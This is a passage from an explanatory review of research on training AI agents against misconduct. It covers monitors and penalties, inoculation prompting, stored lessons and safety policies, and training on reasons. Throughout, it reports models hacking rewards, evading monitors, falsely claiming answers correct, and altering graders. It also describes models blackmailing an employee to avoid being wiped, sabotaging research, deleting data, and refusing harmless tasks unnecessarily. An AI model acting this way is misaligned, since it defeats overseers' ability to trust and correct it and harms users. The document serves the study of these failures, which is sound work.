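Small or infrequent penalties did not stop the hacking. Large, frequent ones suppressed it better, but they also shifted more of the model's learning toward avoiding the monitor. In the harshest setup, which used a probe and penalties of up to twice the reward for a correct solution, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs.

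The researchers also tried dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. With perfect labels, which removed every successful hack, four of ten runs still ended in hacking. Some answers replaced the tests but also solved the problem, so they did not count as hacks. Training continued to reward these answers, and replacing the tests became more common. For the database agent, this would be like dropping every migration that lost data from training while still rewarding those where the agent deleted records that happened to have a backup.

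Easier problems reduced hacking with or without a monitor. On the standard problems, which the model initially solved 20% of the time, all the unmonitored runs ended in hacking. On the easiest set, which it initially solved 49% of the time, 60% of the unmonitored runs did, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training on the easiest set made little difference, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

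The reward calculation suggests why this works. Under the 90% monitor, an honest attempt averages 1.67 if the model solves 49% of problems, but only 0.8 if it solves 20%, which is no better than hacking. If the model cannot solve a problem at all, an honest attempt averages 0.2. A hack that the monitor catches still keeps 0.5 for compiling, the same as an honest failure that the monitor does not penalise, so the penalty cancels the gain from cheating but does not make a caught hack worse than that failure. The database agent would face the same incentive with records that it doesn't know how to repair.

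Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the other two tasks, using more sensitive monitors, easier problems and either a stronger judge or a probe that dropped flagged answers. In medical chat, the improved judge cut hacking by 23.2 percentage points compared with no monitor, to the same rate as in models trained without the flaw. Performance did not suffer. The improved probe did almost as well, whereas the simple probe had not reduced hacking.

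The biography results were more mixed. The improved judge reduced hacking by 86.2 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9. When the model was trained without a monitor, Wikipedia supported 11% of the claims in its biographies, down from 23% before training. With the improved judge, the share rose to 32%, well below the 49% for models trained without the flaw. The penalty prevented most of the invention but could not fully make up for a reward that overvalued detail.

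These experiments used one small model that did not reason before answering, and the researchers knew exactly what counted as a hack. Larger models may find subtler ways to avoid a monitor, and real flaws are often harder to label.

Another approach does not try to detect hacks, so the model has no detector to learn to evade. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* adds a term to training that discourages the model from changing how it predicts the words of the prompt, but leaves it free to change its answers. Across three tasks, this kept the rate of hacking below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training.

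### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting keeps the bad examples in the training data but changes the requests they answer. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on answers that contained unwanted behaviour, adding an instruction to every training prompt that asked for that behaviour. For code that cheated on its tests, one instruction began "Your code should only work on the provided test case". They then tested the models without the instruction.

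In Wichers and colleagues' explanation, the instruction removes the pressure on the model to adopt the behaviour in general. Suppose a model can answer with either a hack or an honest solution, and the training example is a hack. In the simplest case, supervised fine-tuning raises the score of the hack in proportion to

1 − π(hack | prompt)

With an ordinary prompt, the model might give the hack a probability of 1%, so the push is 0.99. If the instruction raises this probability to 90%, the push is only 0.10. The model already does what the example demonstrates, so training on it does little to change the model's behaviour under ordinary prompts. The model can still learn other things from the same examples, such as how to write valid Python.

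Inoculation prompting worked in four settings: cheating on coding tests, relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreeing with users' wrong answers in mathematics, and writing abusive replies on Reddit. In the coding experiment, Qwen-2-7B was trained only on solutions that cheated, yet with two of the four inoculation prompts it became better at solving problems than it was before training. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on using another programming language, worked much less well, so the benefit did not come just from using different prompts in training and testing.

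Prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally gave better protection. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues examined. In the fifth, the model was too poor at following instructions for the comparison to work. But small changes in wording could matter a lot. In the mathematics setting, one prompt told the model to behave as if the user's answer were right, and changing "behave" to "respond" made the prompt much less effective.

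Inoculation also requires developers to know which behaviour to ask for, so it cannot protect against a hack that nobody has thought of. In two of the six models tested, it made the model more likely to misbehave when prompted to. Preliminary experiments suggested that the protection may weaken with longer training.

Wichers and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, but others have since tried the method in RL. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gave two Qwen models arithmetic puzzles with a loophole in the checking. Both models exploited the loophole in nearly every training attempt while the inoculation instruction was in place, and almost stopped once it was removed. This is a clear success for ordinary use, but the models had still learned the hack. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that other experiments found only partial protection against reward hacking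 in RL.

A prompt can also present reward hacking as obedience instead of cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) includes an RL prompt that asks the model to "reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" because this will help developers find weaknesses in their environments. If the model has permission to hack, a successful hack doesn't necessarily teach it that breaking rules is rewarded.

This matters because learning one kind of misconduct can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations, which is called emergent misalignment. An Anthropic study found this effect in models that had learned to hack during its production RL, and inoculation prompting substantially reduced it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the study with open models, which often learned to hack but showed the wider misconduct inconsistently.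 The inoculation results were also unclear. A reader pointed out that the prompt that asked for hacking had the highest average rate of misalignment, and Golechha and colleagues agreed that low rates and wide margins of error made it hard to draw conclusions.

### When a cue brings the behaviour back

A model that behaves well without the inoculation prompt may misbehave when a prompt contains something similar. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on innocent-looking personal details that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler in 31% of answers to a question about its name. When they trained it again with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", the persona was suppressed in nine of ten runs tested without a system prompt.

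When the instruction was restored, the nine models claimed to be Hitler almost every time. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at substantial rates, although it means the opposite. Inoculation had made the behaviour rarer in ordinary use but more reliable in response to a cue. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only for very similar instructions, so the risk depends heavily on the wording.

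Training on the model's own answers, as RL does, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. Restoring the instruction produced misaligned replies to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time when another model had written the wrong answers, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. With self-written answers, harmless or opposite instructions no longer triggered any misalignment. In a similar experiment, training Qwen3-32B on its own answers did not substantially help.

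Diluting bad examples with good ones can hide a behaviour in the same way. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversations gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in standard tests. When the prompt asked for the answer in a format that resembled the code, the rate was 25%, which a developer who ran only the standard tests would not have seen.

These weaknesses matter beyond small experiments because, according to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. Africa and Holmes tried to remove the cue by inventing a token that users cannot type. They taught the model to associate it with the bad behaviour, used it as the inoculation prompt, and deleted it before deployment.

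The tests covered harmful advice and several other tasks. After inoculation with an ordinary English prompt, typing that prompt back in produced misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time in the tests where a comparison was possible. With the invented token, the rate was at most 8%. The method failed for harassment and for agreeing with users' wrong answers. Attackers with access to the weights could also recover much of the behaviour in two of the three models, so it was still present in those models.

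*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a related use of an invented token, which stood for a quarantined environment. Related English words still brought the misconduct back. In situations like those used in training, telling the model it was in "quarantine mode", without using the token, raised its misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51.

### Loopholes in the training environment

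Developers can also create such cues by accident. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a study led by IBM's Pin-Yu Chen and presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. In one of the study's four training games, harmful and harmless requests came in different writing styles. The models learned to respond to a request's style instead of whether it was harmful, behaving safely when a prompt looked like a test and unsafely when it looked like ordinary use.

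In the second game, models graded their own answers and faced occasional audits. When audits were rare, the models learned to claim every answer was correct. In the third, the reward for a summary depended on how many words and phrases it shared with a reference text, and capable models produced summaries that scored well but were less useful. In the last, models submitted code to an automatic grader and learned to change the score directly.

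IBM Research argues that flaws in an environment can cause misconduct even if the reward is correct. This explanation fits the game with different writing styles better than the summarisation game, where the score measured the wrong thing. The distinction is still useful because correcting the reward would not remove a misleading pattern in the prompts. Chen recommends balancing the training data, searching for hidden correlations, and testing in varied conditions.

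What the models learned also spread beyond the original games. Learning one exploit generally helped them use or discover others, and a model fine-tuned on the outputs of a model skilled at cheating cheated more. Developers often train new models on the outputs of older ones, so a behaviour that a penalty has only hidden could pass to a later model. That model might not respond to the same cues, so the old monitor might not catch the behaviour reliably.

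### When a penalty removes a behaviour

A penalty is most likely to remove a behaviour if the monitor's mistakes have no pattern that the model can find and if honest work earns more reward than the behaviour, even on difficult tasks. The monitor also has to cover the full range of situations where the behaviour could occur. Otherwise, training may only move the behaviour to situations where the monitor misses it or the penalty doesn't apply.

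For the database agent, this favours checking the result over reading the commands. Software could compare the database with a protected copy after every training task and penalise any missing or altered record, whichever command caused the change. This check would be much harder to cheat than a judge that looks for suspicious commands. The agent would also have to receive more reward for stopping to ask about records it cannot repair than for a detected deletion. The training tasks would need to vary in style and urgency so that the agent did not learn to be cautious only with requests that look like tests.

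A developer would then have to test the agent without relying on the training monitor, and include prompts that resemble the ones used in training. Experiments by Dubiński and colleagues show that a low rate of misconduct in standard tests does not establish that the behaviour is gone. Even a wide search can miss a cue that brings it back.

A more direct approach is to confine the behaviour to a part of the model that developers can delete. Africa and Holmes compared their invented token with GRAFT, which sends the updates from flagged examples into separate parameters and removes those parameters before deployment. On the harmful-advice tasks, GRAFT left less of the bad behaviour than the token did, but two of the three models also kept less of what the researchers wanted them to learn. GRAFT still relies on somebody flagging the right examples, so behaviour that goes undetected during training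 can remain after the deletion.

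## Lessons kept in context or in stored notes

An agent can learn from an outcome without any change to its weights. It reads what happened and writes down a lesson. Software then adds the lesson to the agent's prompt when a similar task comes up. The database agent's note about the lost week of orders is a simple example.

### From an outcome to a lesson

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, introduced this method as a cheaper alternative to reinforcement learning. It works in a loop:

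1. A language model attempts the task, with any earlier lessons in its prompt.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt. It can be another language model, a program or a simple rule.
3. A model reads the attempt, the score and the earlier lessons, and writes down what went wrong and what to do differently.
4. The software saves this text for the next attempt. It keeps only the latest one to three lessons, so that the prompt does not grow too long.

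The researchers tested the loop on AlfWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, such as finding a spatula or chilling a tomato. The agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts. An agent that retried without writing lessons stopped improving after six or seven rounds. In a separate test of question answering, writing a lesson raised accuracy by 8 percentage points more than showing the agent its previous attempt.

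In these experiments, the environment reset after each failure and the agent tried the same task again. A company cannot reset a deleted database, so a lesson about deletion is useful only if it carries over to other tasks. Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the model's ability to evaluate itself and has no formal guarantee of success.

Later systems store many more lessons and retrieve a few for each task. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the agent's output as

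y = π([x; M(x)])

where x is the new task, M(x) is the set of notes retrieved for it, and π is the policy, which never changes. All the learning is in M. The notes can be raw records of past attempts, corrected versions of those records, or general rules drawn from many attempts. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, describe the field as moving from the first of these towards the last.

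### How models weigh costs in a history

With a raw record, the model must judge for itself how serious a risk is. People do this inconsistently. They tend to give a small chance of a large loss too much weight when they are told the odds, and too little when they learn the odds by choosing repeatedly and seeing what happens. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) tested the second half of this pattern on 110 people and two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one task, each participant chose 100 times between a safe option that always gave 0 and a risky one that gained 1 nine times in ten and lost 10 otherwise. The risky option loses 0.1 per choice on average, yet people chose it 71% of the time. One likely reason is that recent experience often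 includes no losses. With a 10% chance of losing, five results in a row will be free of losses 59% of the time.

The models chose the risky option more often still, 74% to 90% of the time, even when every prompt contained the full list of past results. Right after a large loss, they almost always switched to the safe option, but one round later they chose as if the loss had never happened. A strategy of picking whichever option had paid better in the last round predicted 78% to 91% of the models' choices, depending on the model and the format, compared with 67% of people's.

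These models are now old, and newer ones can do much better. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices between two gambles. They either stated the odds, such as a 70% chance of $100, or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble. They compared each participant's choices with those of an imaginary player who always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff.

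The leading reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, chose much like the payoff-maximising player in both formats. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little when they saw a list instead of the odds, though Gemini 2.5 Pro changed more. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 matched that player much less closely even when given the odds, and the lists made them considerably worse. Smaller open models trained to reason also had large gaps between the two formats, so reasoning alone does not solve the problem. Ge and colleagues suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains much of the difference between reasoning and conversational models.

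People did the opposite, coming closer to maximising their payoff when they saw the lists. This does not contradict the earlier experiment, because people can see every loss at once in a complete list but have to remember their losses after making 60 choices. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, chosen to bring out human biases, so it is better evidence about differences between models than about how well people handle risk.

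These results favour giving the database agent a note that states the odds of disaster, rather than a log of past migrations. If the shortcut destroys data once in 10,000 times, a log of 100 migrations has a 99% chance of containing no disaster. A one-sentence note can record a disaster from years ago and include an estimate of how often to expect another.

An agent that weighs a risk correctly may still take it, because a predicted loss, like a penalty, deters the agent only if it outweighs the gain from the shortcut. To give the agent a constraint, the note has to include a rule against deleting the records, as well as what happened when the agent deleted them.

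### Harmless experience and weaker refusals

Most stored notes concern ordinary work, and Zhao and colleagues tested whether such notes affect safety. They let agents built on seven models collect experience from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful ones. With all seven models, the agents carried out more of the harmful tasks than they had before collecting that experience.

A longer prompt can itself make a model behave worse, so as a control, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful web-browsing tasks that each agent carried out.

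| Model | No notes | Notes from harmless tasks | Extra text of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the notes therefore accounted for nearly all of the increase. When Zhao and colleagues examined individual failures, they found that most of the notes described how to complete a task but not when to stop. Retrieving more of them made GPT-4o's behaviour worse, although each note was harmless. The agents did not recover as they gained experience, even in runs of more than 800 steps.

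Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a larger effect in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent initially refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. It then spent three rounds solving ordinary software problems and summarising the strategies that worked. With these summaries in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

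They also found that agents copied shortcuts that had earned good ratings. The researchers wrote 40 short histories of past interactions in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each followed by a new request. In one history, the agent had succeeded when it reassured users, and an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro then told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Across seven models, agents chose a previously successful action that now harmed the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average. Without the histories, none of the models did this. Since the researchers designed the histories to be misleading, the figure measures how readily models follow a bad pattern, not how often such patterns arise.

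In a separate simulation, the pattern developed by itself. A customer service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. By round 60 it had concluded that refunds lead to high ratings, and its safety had dropped sharply. A penalty or reward usually shifts a policy in small steps, but one misleading note can change an agent's behaviour at once. This is also another case of feedback that arrives too early, because the customer rated the refund before anyone counted what it cost the business.

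One possible remedy is to store refusals as well. Zhao and colleagues added notes from 50 harmful tasks to the notes from ordinary tasks. Notes that recorded refusals largely stopped the rise in harmful behaviour, even when mixed with notes from harmful tasks the agent had completed. But the agent also began to refuse harmless requests and completed fewer of its ordinary tasks.

### Testing a lesson before storing it

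An agent that refuses too much and one that refunds too freely have both applied a lesson outside the situations it came from. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *When Should Agents Remember?* by adding one lesson at a time to an agent's memory. They tested each lesson on similar tasks, tasks that looked similar but called for different behaviour, and tasks the agent could already do. Many lessons improved performance on the similar tasks but worsened it on the lookalikes. Broad lessons did more harm on the lookalikes than specific ones, and also did more harm on the tasks the agent could already do.

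Suppose the database agent completes a practice migration in which every unconverted record is a duplicate. It writes the note "delete records that fail to convert", which works on the next ten practice databases. Following that note would be disastrous on a database that holds the only copy of its orders.

Tang and colleagues treat each lesson as a hypothesis. The agent must state when the lesson applies, what to do differently, what result to expect, and how to check that result. The software then adds the lesson temporarily and runs three sets of tests, by default 8 on similar tasks, 16 on lookalike tasks and 16 on tasks the agent has already solved. It stores the lesson only if it helps on the first set and does almost no harm on the other two. If a useful lesson fails in a recognisable group of cases, the system can narrow the lesson's scope once.

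In one run, the system stored 104 of 380 candidate lessons, and these failed 1.3% of the lookalike tests. The system rejected another 101 lessons that were useful enough to pass the first set of tests. Those failed 22.8% of the lookalike tests, so an agent that kept every lesson that seemed to help would have stored many bad ones. When the researchers removed the lookalike tests, the share of stored lessons that proved harmful rose from 3.6% to 10.6%.

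Sixteen tests are few for a safety rule, because a lesson that does harm in 17% of lookalike cases would still pass 16 independent tests about one time in 20. Tang and colleagues prove that a stricter version, which allows for this uncertainty, keeps the true rates of harm within chosen limits with high probability. The proof requires fresh tests that represent the cases the agent will meet, so somebody has to think of including cases such as a database with no backup. The method also needs a reliable way to check results. Lessons were least risky in mathematics and coding, where a program can verify the answer, and performance fell when a language model's judgement replaced the full set of tests.

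### Safety policies written from harmful episodes

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) stores lessons specifically to prevent harm. It begins with a fixed-weight agent and an empty library of policies, which are rules written in words. After each task, a judge reviews everything the agent did and the results its tools returned. If the judge finds harm, it writes a diagnosis, and another model turns this into a policy. Each policy describes the vulnerability, where the policy applies, the warning signs, how to respond, and how the harm came about.

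The software arranges the policies in a tree, with general rules above specific ones, and merges duplicates. Before each new task, it adds up to three relevant policies to the prompt, along with the general rules above them. The general rules are meant to cover variations that the specific ones don't.

Le and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek V4 Flash against two automated attackers, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, which keep rewording harmful requests until the agent complies. A third test, RedCode, measured how often the agent ran risky code. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded as the researchers added each part of the memory.

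| Memory | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming | RedCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 50.0 | 95.6 |
| Records of past successful attacks | 42.3 | 19.7 | 25.6 |
| Policies written from those records | 28.1 | 14.0 | 13.7 |
| Policies arranged in a tree | 17.8 | 7.8 | 11.3 |

The records alone produced most of the improvement, but turning them into rules helped further. A guard that used the same model to check the agent's actions one at a time did far worse, stopping only about a tenth of AutoDAN-Turbo's attacks. The gains were smaller on models that were already harder to attack. On Kimi K3, for example, AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate fell from 19.4% to 10.4%.

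The library also helped against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. On AgentDojo, a standard test, the success rate of these attacks fell from 49.0% to 0.4%, and the agent did as well as before on tasks without an attack.

In another test, the library made the agent perform worse on harmless tasks. When Le and colleagues applied 14 policies that the system had written from 11 harmful episodes, the agent's score fell from 66.9% to 64.7%, and the rate of unnecessary refusals rose from zero to 5.1%. Letting the system keep learning during the harmless tasks lowered the score to 63.1%. The judge had misclassified some legitimate tasks as harmful, and the new policies then blocked similar tasks.

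This method can write a policy only after a harmful episode, so the earliest attacks, made while the library was empty, often succeeded. Developers can reduce this problem by supplying policies from attacks staged in advance. But in each experiment the later attacks came from the same benchmark as the earlier ones, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that the library may not cover attacks very different from those it has recorded.

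### A guardrail that learns from complaints

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to an external filter. The system starts with a guardrail, a language model that allows or refuses each action. Users report some of the guardrail's mistakes, and the system turns their reports into broad written policies. Where similar cases received different verdicts, it also writes narrower local rules. For instance, colleagues may generally share routine information, but sharing a client's insurance details requires a clear need to know.

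Some complaints will be wrong, so the system does not use a broad policy until enough evidence supports it. It counts the cases that support the policy, s, and those that contradict it, c, and calculates a cautious estimate of the policy's reliability:

confidence = lower δ-quantile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

The Beta distribution describes how plausible each value of the policy's true accuracy is given the counts, and δ sets how pessimistic the estimate is. With δ at 5%, a policy with one supporting case and no contradictions has a confidence of 0.22. A policy with 20 supporting cases and no contradictions has a confidence of 0.87 because there is more evidence for it.

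Kim and colleagues simulated several days of use on three sets of test cases about privacy and harmful tasks. They measured performance with an F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and falls with both missed harms and unnecessary refusals. The original guardrail scored 0.818, and adding stored policies raised the score to 0.962. When the researchers reversed 20% of the users' reports at random, the version with stored policies scored 0.917 with its confidence check and 0.854 without it. With no false reports, removing the local rules lowered the score from 0.962 to 0.931, so some of the improvement came from not stating lessons too broadly.

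The reversed reports were random, and random errors are the easiest kind to tolerate, as in the experiments with simulated training monitors. Real complaints are likely to follow patterns. If most of a company's engineers found it annoying to confirm deletions, they would all report the confirmation as a mistake. Because their reports would agree, the system would become more confident in a policy that allows deletions without asking.

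### Whether the agent reads and follows the note

A single lesson is easier to remove from stored notes than from a trained model, because people can read and delete the notes. An engineer who finds the note linking refunds with high ratings can delete it, and the agent's earlier behaviour should return.

However, someone has to notice the bad note first. Luo and colleagues warn that outdated knowledge often fails without visible signs because it can still look relevant to the task. A note reading "deletion is safe because we keep nightly backups" will still match questions about deletion after the company stops making backups. Errors can also spread when an agent relies on a faulty note to write new notes.

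The agent may never see a correct note, because many systems choose notes by comparing their text with the text of the new task. A request to "free up some storage" may not resemble a note about migrating customer records, even if the agent ends up deleting the same files in both tasks.

The agent must also follow the note, but how closely it should do so depends on whether the note is good. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references and make an independent decision. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. But an agent that treats all its notes as suggestions might give less weight to one that forbids deletion. A company would do better to keep safety rules separate from working tips and tell the agent to treat only the tips as suggestions.

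Even a rule in the prompt can disappear during a long task. When the context is nearly full, many agents replace it with a summary, a process called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that summaries of real coding sessions dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than descriptions of what to build. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example in which the summary leaves out a user's restriction and describes the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. An agent working from that summary could break the restriction without knowing it.

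An attacker can exploit the same weakness. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes an attack that causes the summary to omit a legitimate constraint. As a defence, *Lost in Context Compaction* proposes extracting the user's constraints and storing them separately from the summary. This protects the constraints from careless summarising, but it relies on additional software to identify them.

A stored lesson is therefore not a learned constraint in the strict sense, because an outside system has to keep it and deliver it. This makes the lesson easy to transfer, since a company that switches to a different model can give the new one the same notes. But the lesson is lost if the company moves the agent to another platform and nobody copies the notes. The agent will then have no warning about the last batch of unconverted records when it receives another.

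## Training on reasons and examples of good judgement

A lesson kept in notes affects a model only if the software supplies it to the model. Developers can instead train the reason for a rule into the model's weights, using written examples of good judgement or documents that explain how the model should behave. This is the main alternative to learning from consequences. Unlike a penalty, a written example can explain what was wrong with an action, and nobody has to suffer a loss first.

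### Blackmail, sabotage and framing

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model handles a company's email and has instructions to serve American interests. The emails show that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. The model can accept the wipe or threaten to expose the affair. Two other tests give the model a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Researchers call such tests honeypots because each contains a tempting opportunity to misbehave.

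In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Anthropic's Claude 4 models failed these tests mainly because nearly all of their safety training consisted of conversations with a user, in which the model had no software tools. That training had been enough for a chatbot. But when the model had tools and a goal of its own to pursue, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it probably from science fiction. The researchers also considered whether the safety training had accidentally rewarded misconduct, or whether bad habits had spread from other training, such as coding.

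Two results support this diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so its safety training had apparently become tied to the Claude character. Misconduct also fell during further RL, which would be surprising if RL had caused it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that tendencies from pretraining are hard to overwrite, and cite evidence that models revert to them.

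A small change to the old safety training helped close the gap. The researchers kept the same harmful requests but added tool descriptions and more varied instructions. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour on the honeypots improved faster than before.

### Copying the right action

Kutasov and colleagues tried to reduce misconduct by training on scenarios like the tests. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model declined to do so. Average misconduct across the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

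The researchers next produced examples by giving the model extra instructions while it wrote its answers, such as to act openly, respect established rules and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training. The model declined in these examples too, but was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons. Training on the best set cut misconduct to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

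One possible explanation comes from the formula behind inoculation prompting, in which training pushes a model less towards an answer it was already likely to give. A model that misbehaves 22% of the time already declines 78% of the time, so another example of declining gives an average push of about 0.22. If the model would explain its ethical reasons only 10% of the time, an example that includes them would give a push of 0.90, and the model might then use the same reasoning where it would otherwise have misbehaved.

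An experiment that reversed inoculation fits this explanation. The researchers trained a model on examples of good behaviour, each preceded by an instruction to be ruthless. This reduced misconduct more than training without the instruction, presumably because good behaviour is less likely after such an instruction, so each example has a larger effect.

### Advice on someone else's dilemma

Training on close copies of a test can hide a problem without solving it. After training on the synthetic dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on the dilemmas.

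Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. An engineer might ask, for example, whether to delete some awkward records to meet a deadline. The main steps were:

1. The researchers divided Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants the model to have, into short sections.
2. Claude wrote scenarios in which a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and then revised them.
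3. Claude drafted a reply to each user, with an instruction to follow the constitution.
4. Claude compared the whole conversation with the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the reply to match it more closely.

Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct to about 1%, the same as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas modelled on the tests. The model trained on the advice also had the best overall score of those compared on a broader automated assessment of misconduct. When the researchers left out the final rewrite, misconduct was 19%, barely lower than before training. Most of the benefit therefore depended on the quality of the advice, and the topic of the conversations alone did little.

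This is good evidence that a constraint learned in conversation can carry over to an agent with tools, but weaker evidence that the reasons caused the improvement. The rewrite could have changed the recommended action, tone or level of detail as well as the reasons, and none of these experiments varied the reasons alone.

### Documents and stories

The researchers also tried to change the model's prior expectations about how AIs behave. They continued training a base model on documents that resembled ordinary pretraining text, some discussing the constitution and others telling stories about AIs that behaved well. After light fine-tuning on conversations, the model used blackmail in 19% of tests, compared with 65% for a model that wasn't trained on the documents.

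The stories did not mention blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. They narrated the AI's thoughts as it set boundaries, coped with self-criticism or stayed calm. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether the psychological content mattered or whether other stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked too.

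Models learned the contents of the constitution better from training on documents than from training on questions and answers containing the same information. The researchers suggest that models have already learned to take in facts from documents, whereas training on chat answers may teach them that the assistant makes things up about the topic. But the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe, so they had not fully adopted the character they could describe.

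To see whether the gains would last, the researchers ran RL on four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had trained on the documents. The gains lasted, and misconduct continued to fall. This was a fairly gentle test because the RL itself rewarded harmless behaviour, so it does not show what would happen if the RL tasks gave the model a reason to cheat.

Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to hack its rewards in environments that encourage it. They tested mainly small and medium-sized models, and cannot rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss. They also say that Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the honeypots does not guarantee its safety elsewhere.

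Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, including Opus 4.6, the model behind the PocketOS deletion. In that case the agent misread a routine task and did not recognise that it faced a dilemma, so good judgement about dilemmas was of little use.

### The same examples with different lessons

Examples of good behaviour usually fit more than one rule, like the CoinRun levels in which the coin was always on the right. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) uses documents to teach the model which rule the examples are meant to convey. A model spec is a developer's written description of how a model should behave. Between pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning on examples, the model trains on many synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.

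In their first experiment, they trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on different documents, then on the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents explained these preferences by a belief in affordability, and the other's by a preference for American culture. The first copy went on to favour cheaper art, transport and clothing. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The conversations were identical, so the documents must have caused the difference.

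The researchers then applied the method to a more serious problem. In their tests, an agent that handles a company's email discovers that the company may replace it, and can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. The spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model should distrust the idea that good ends justify harmful means, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were only short conversations, without tools or long tasks.

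Training on both the documents and examples with written reasoning reduced misconduct from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on the examples alone left it at 48% and 14%, and the documents alone were also much less effective than the combination. However, when Li and colleagues increased the number of examples to as many as 80,000, Qwen3-32B reached almost zero misconduct with or without the documents. For that model, the main benefit of the documents may have been to reduce the number of examples needed.

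They also compared explaining rules with making them more detailed. Three specs shared the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another also explained the values behind them, and the third, which was as long as the second, split them into many narrower rules. Both longer specs reduced misconduct compared with the rules alone.

The explanations had a clearer advantage against one failure, in which the model reinterpreted a safety rule to justify causing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the basic rules, 12% with the narrower rules and 2% with the explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. For example, an agent told only to protect the database's integrity might decide that this requires deleting every record that fails to convert. Explaining that customers depend on those records would make the rule harder to misread.

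### When examples outweigh the documents

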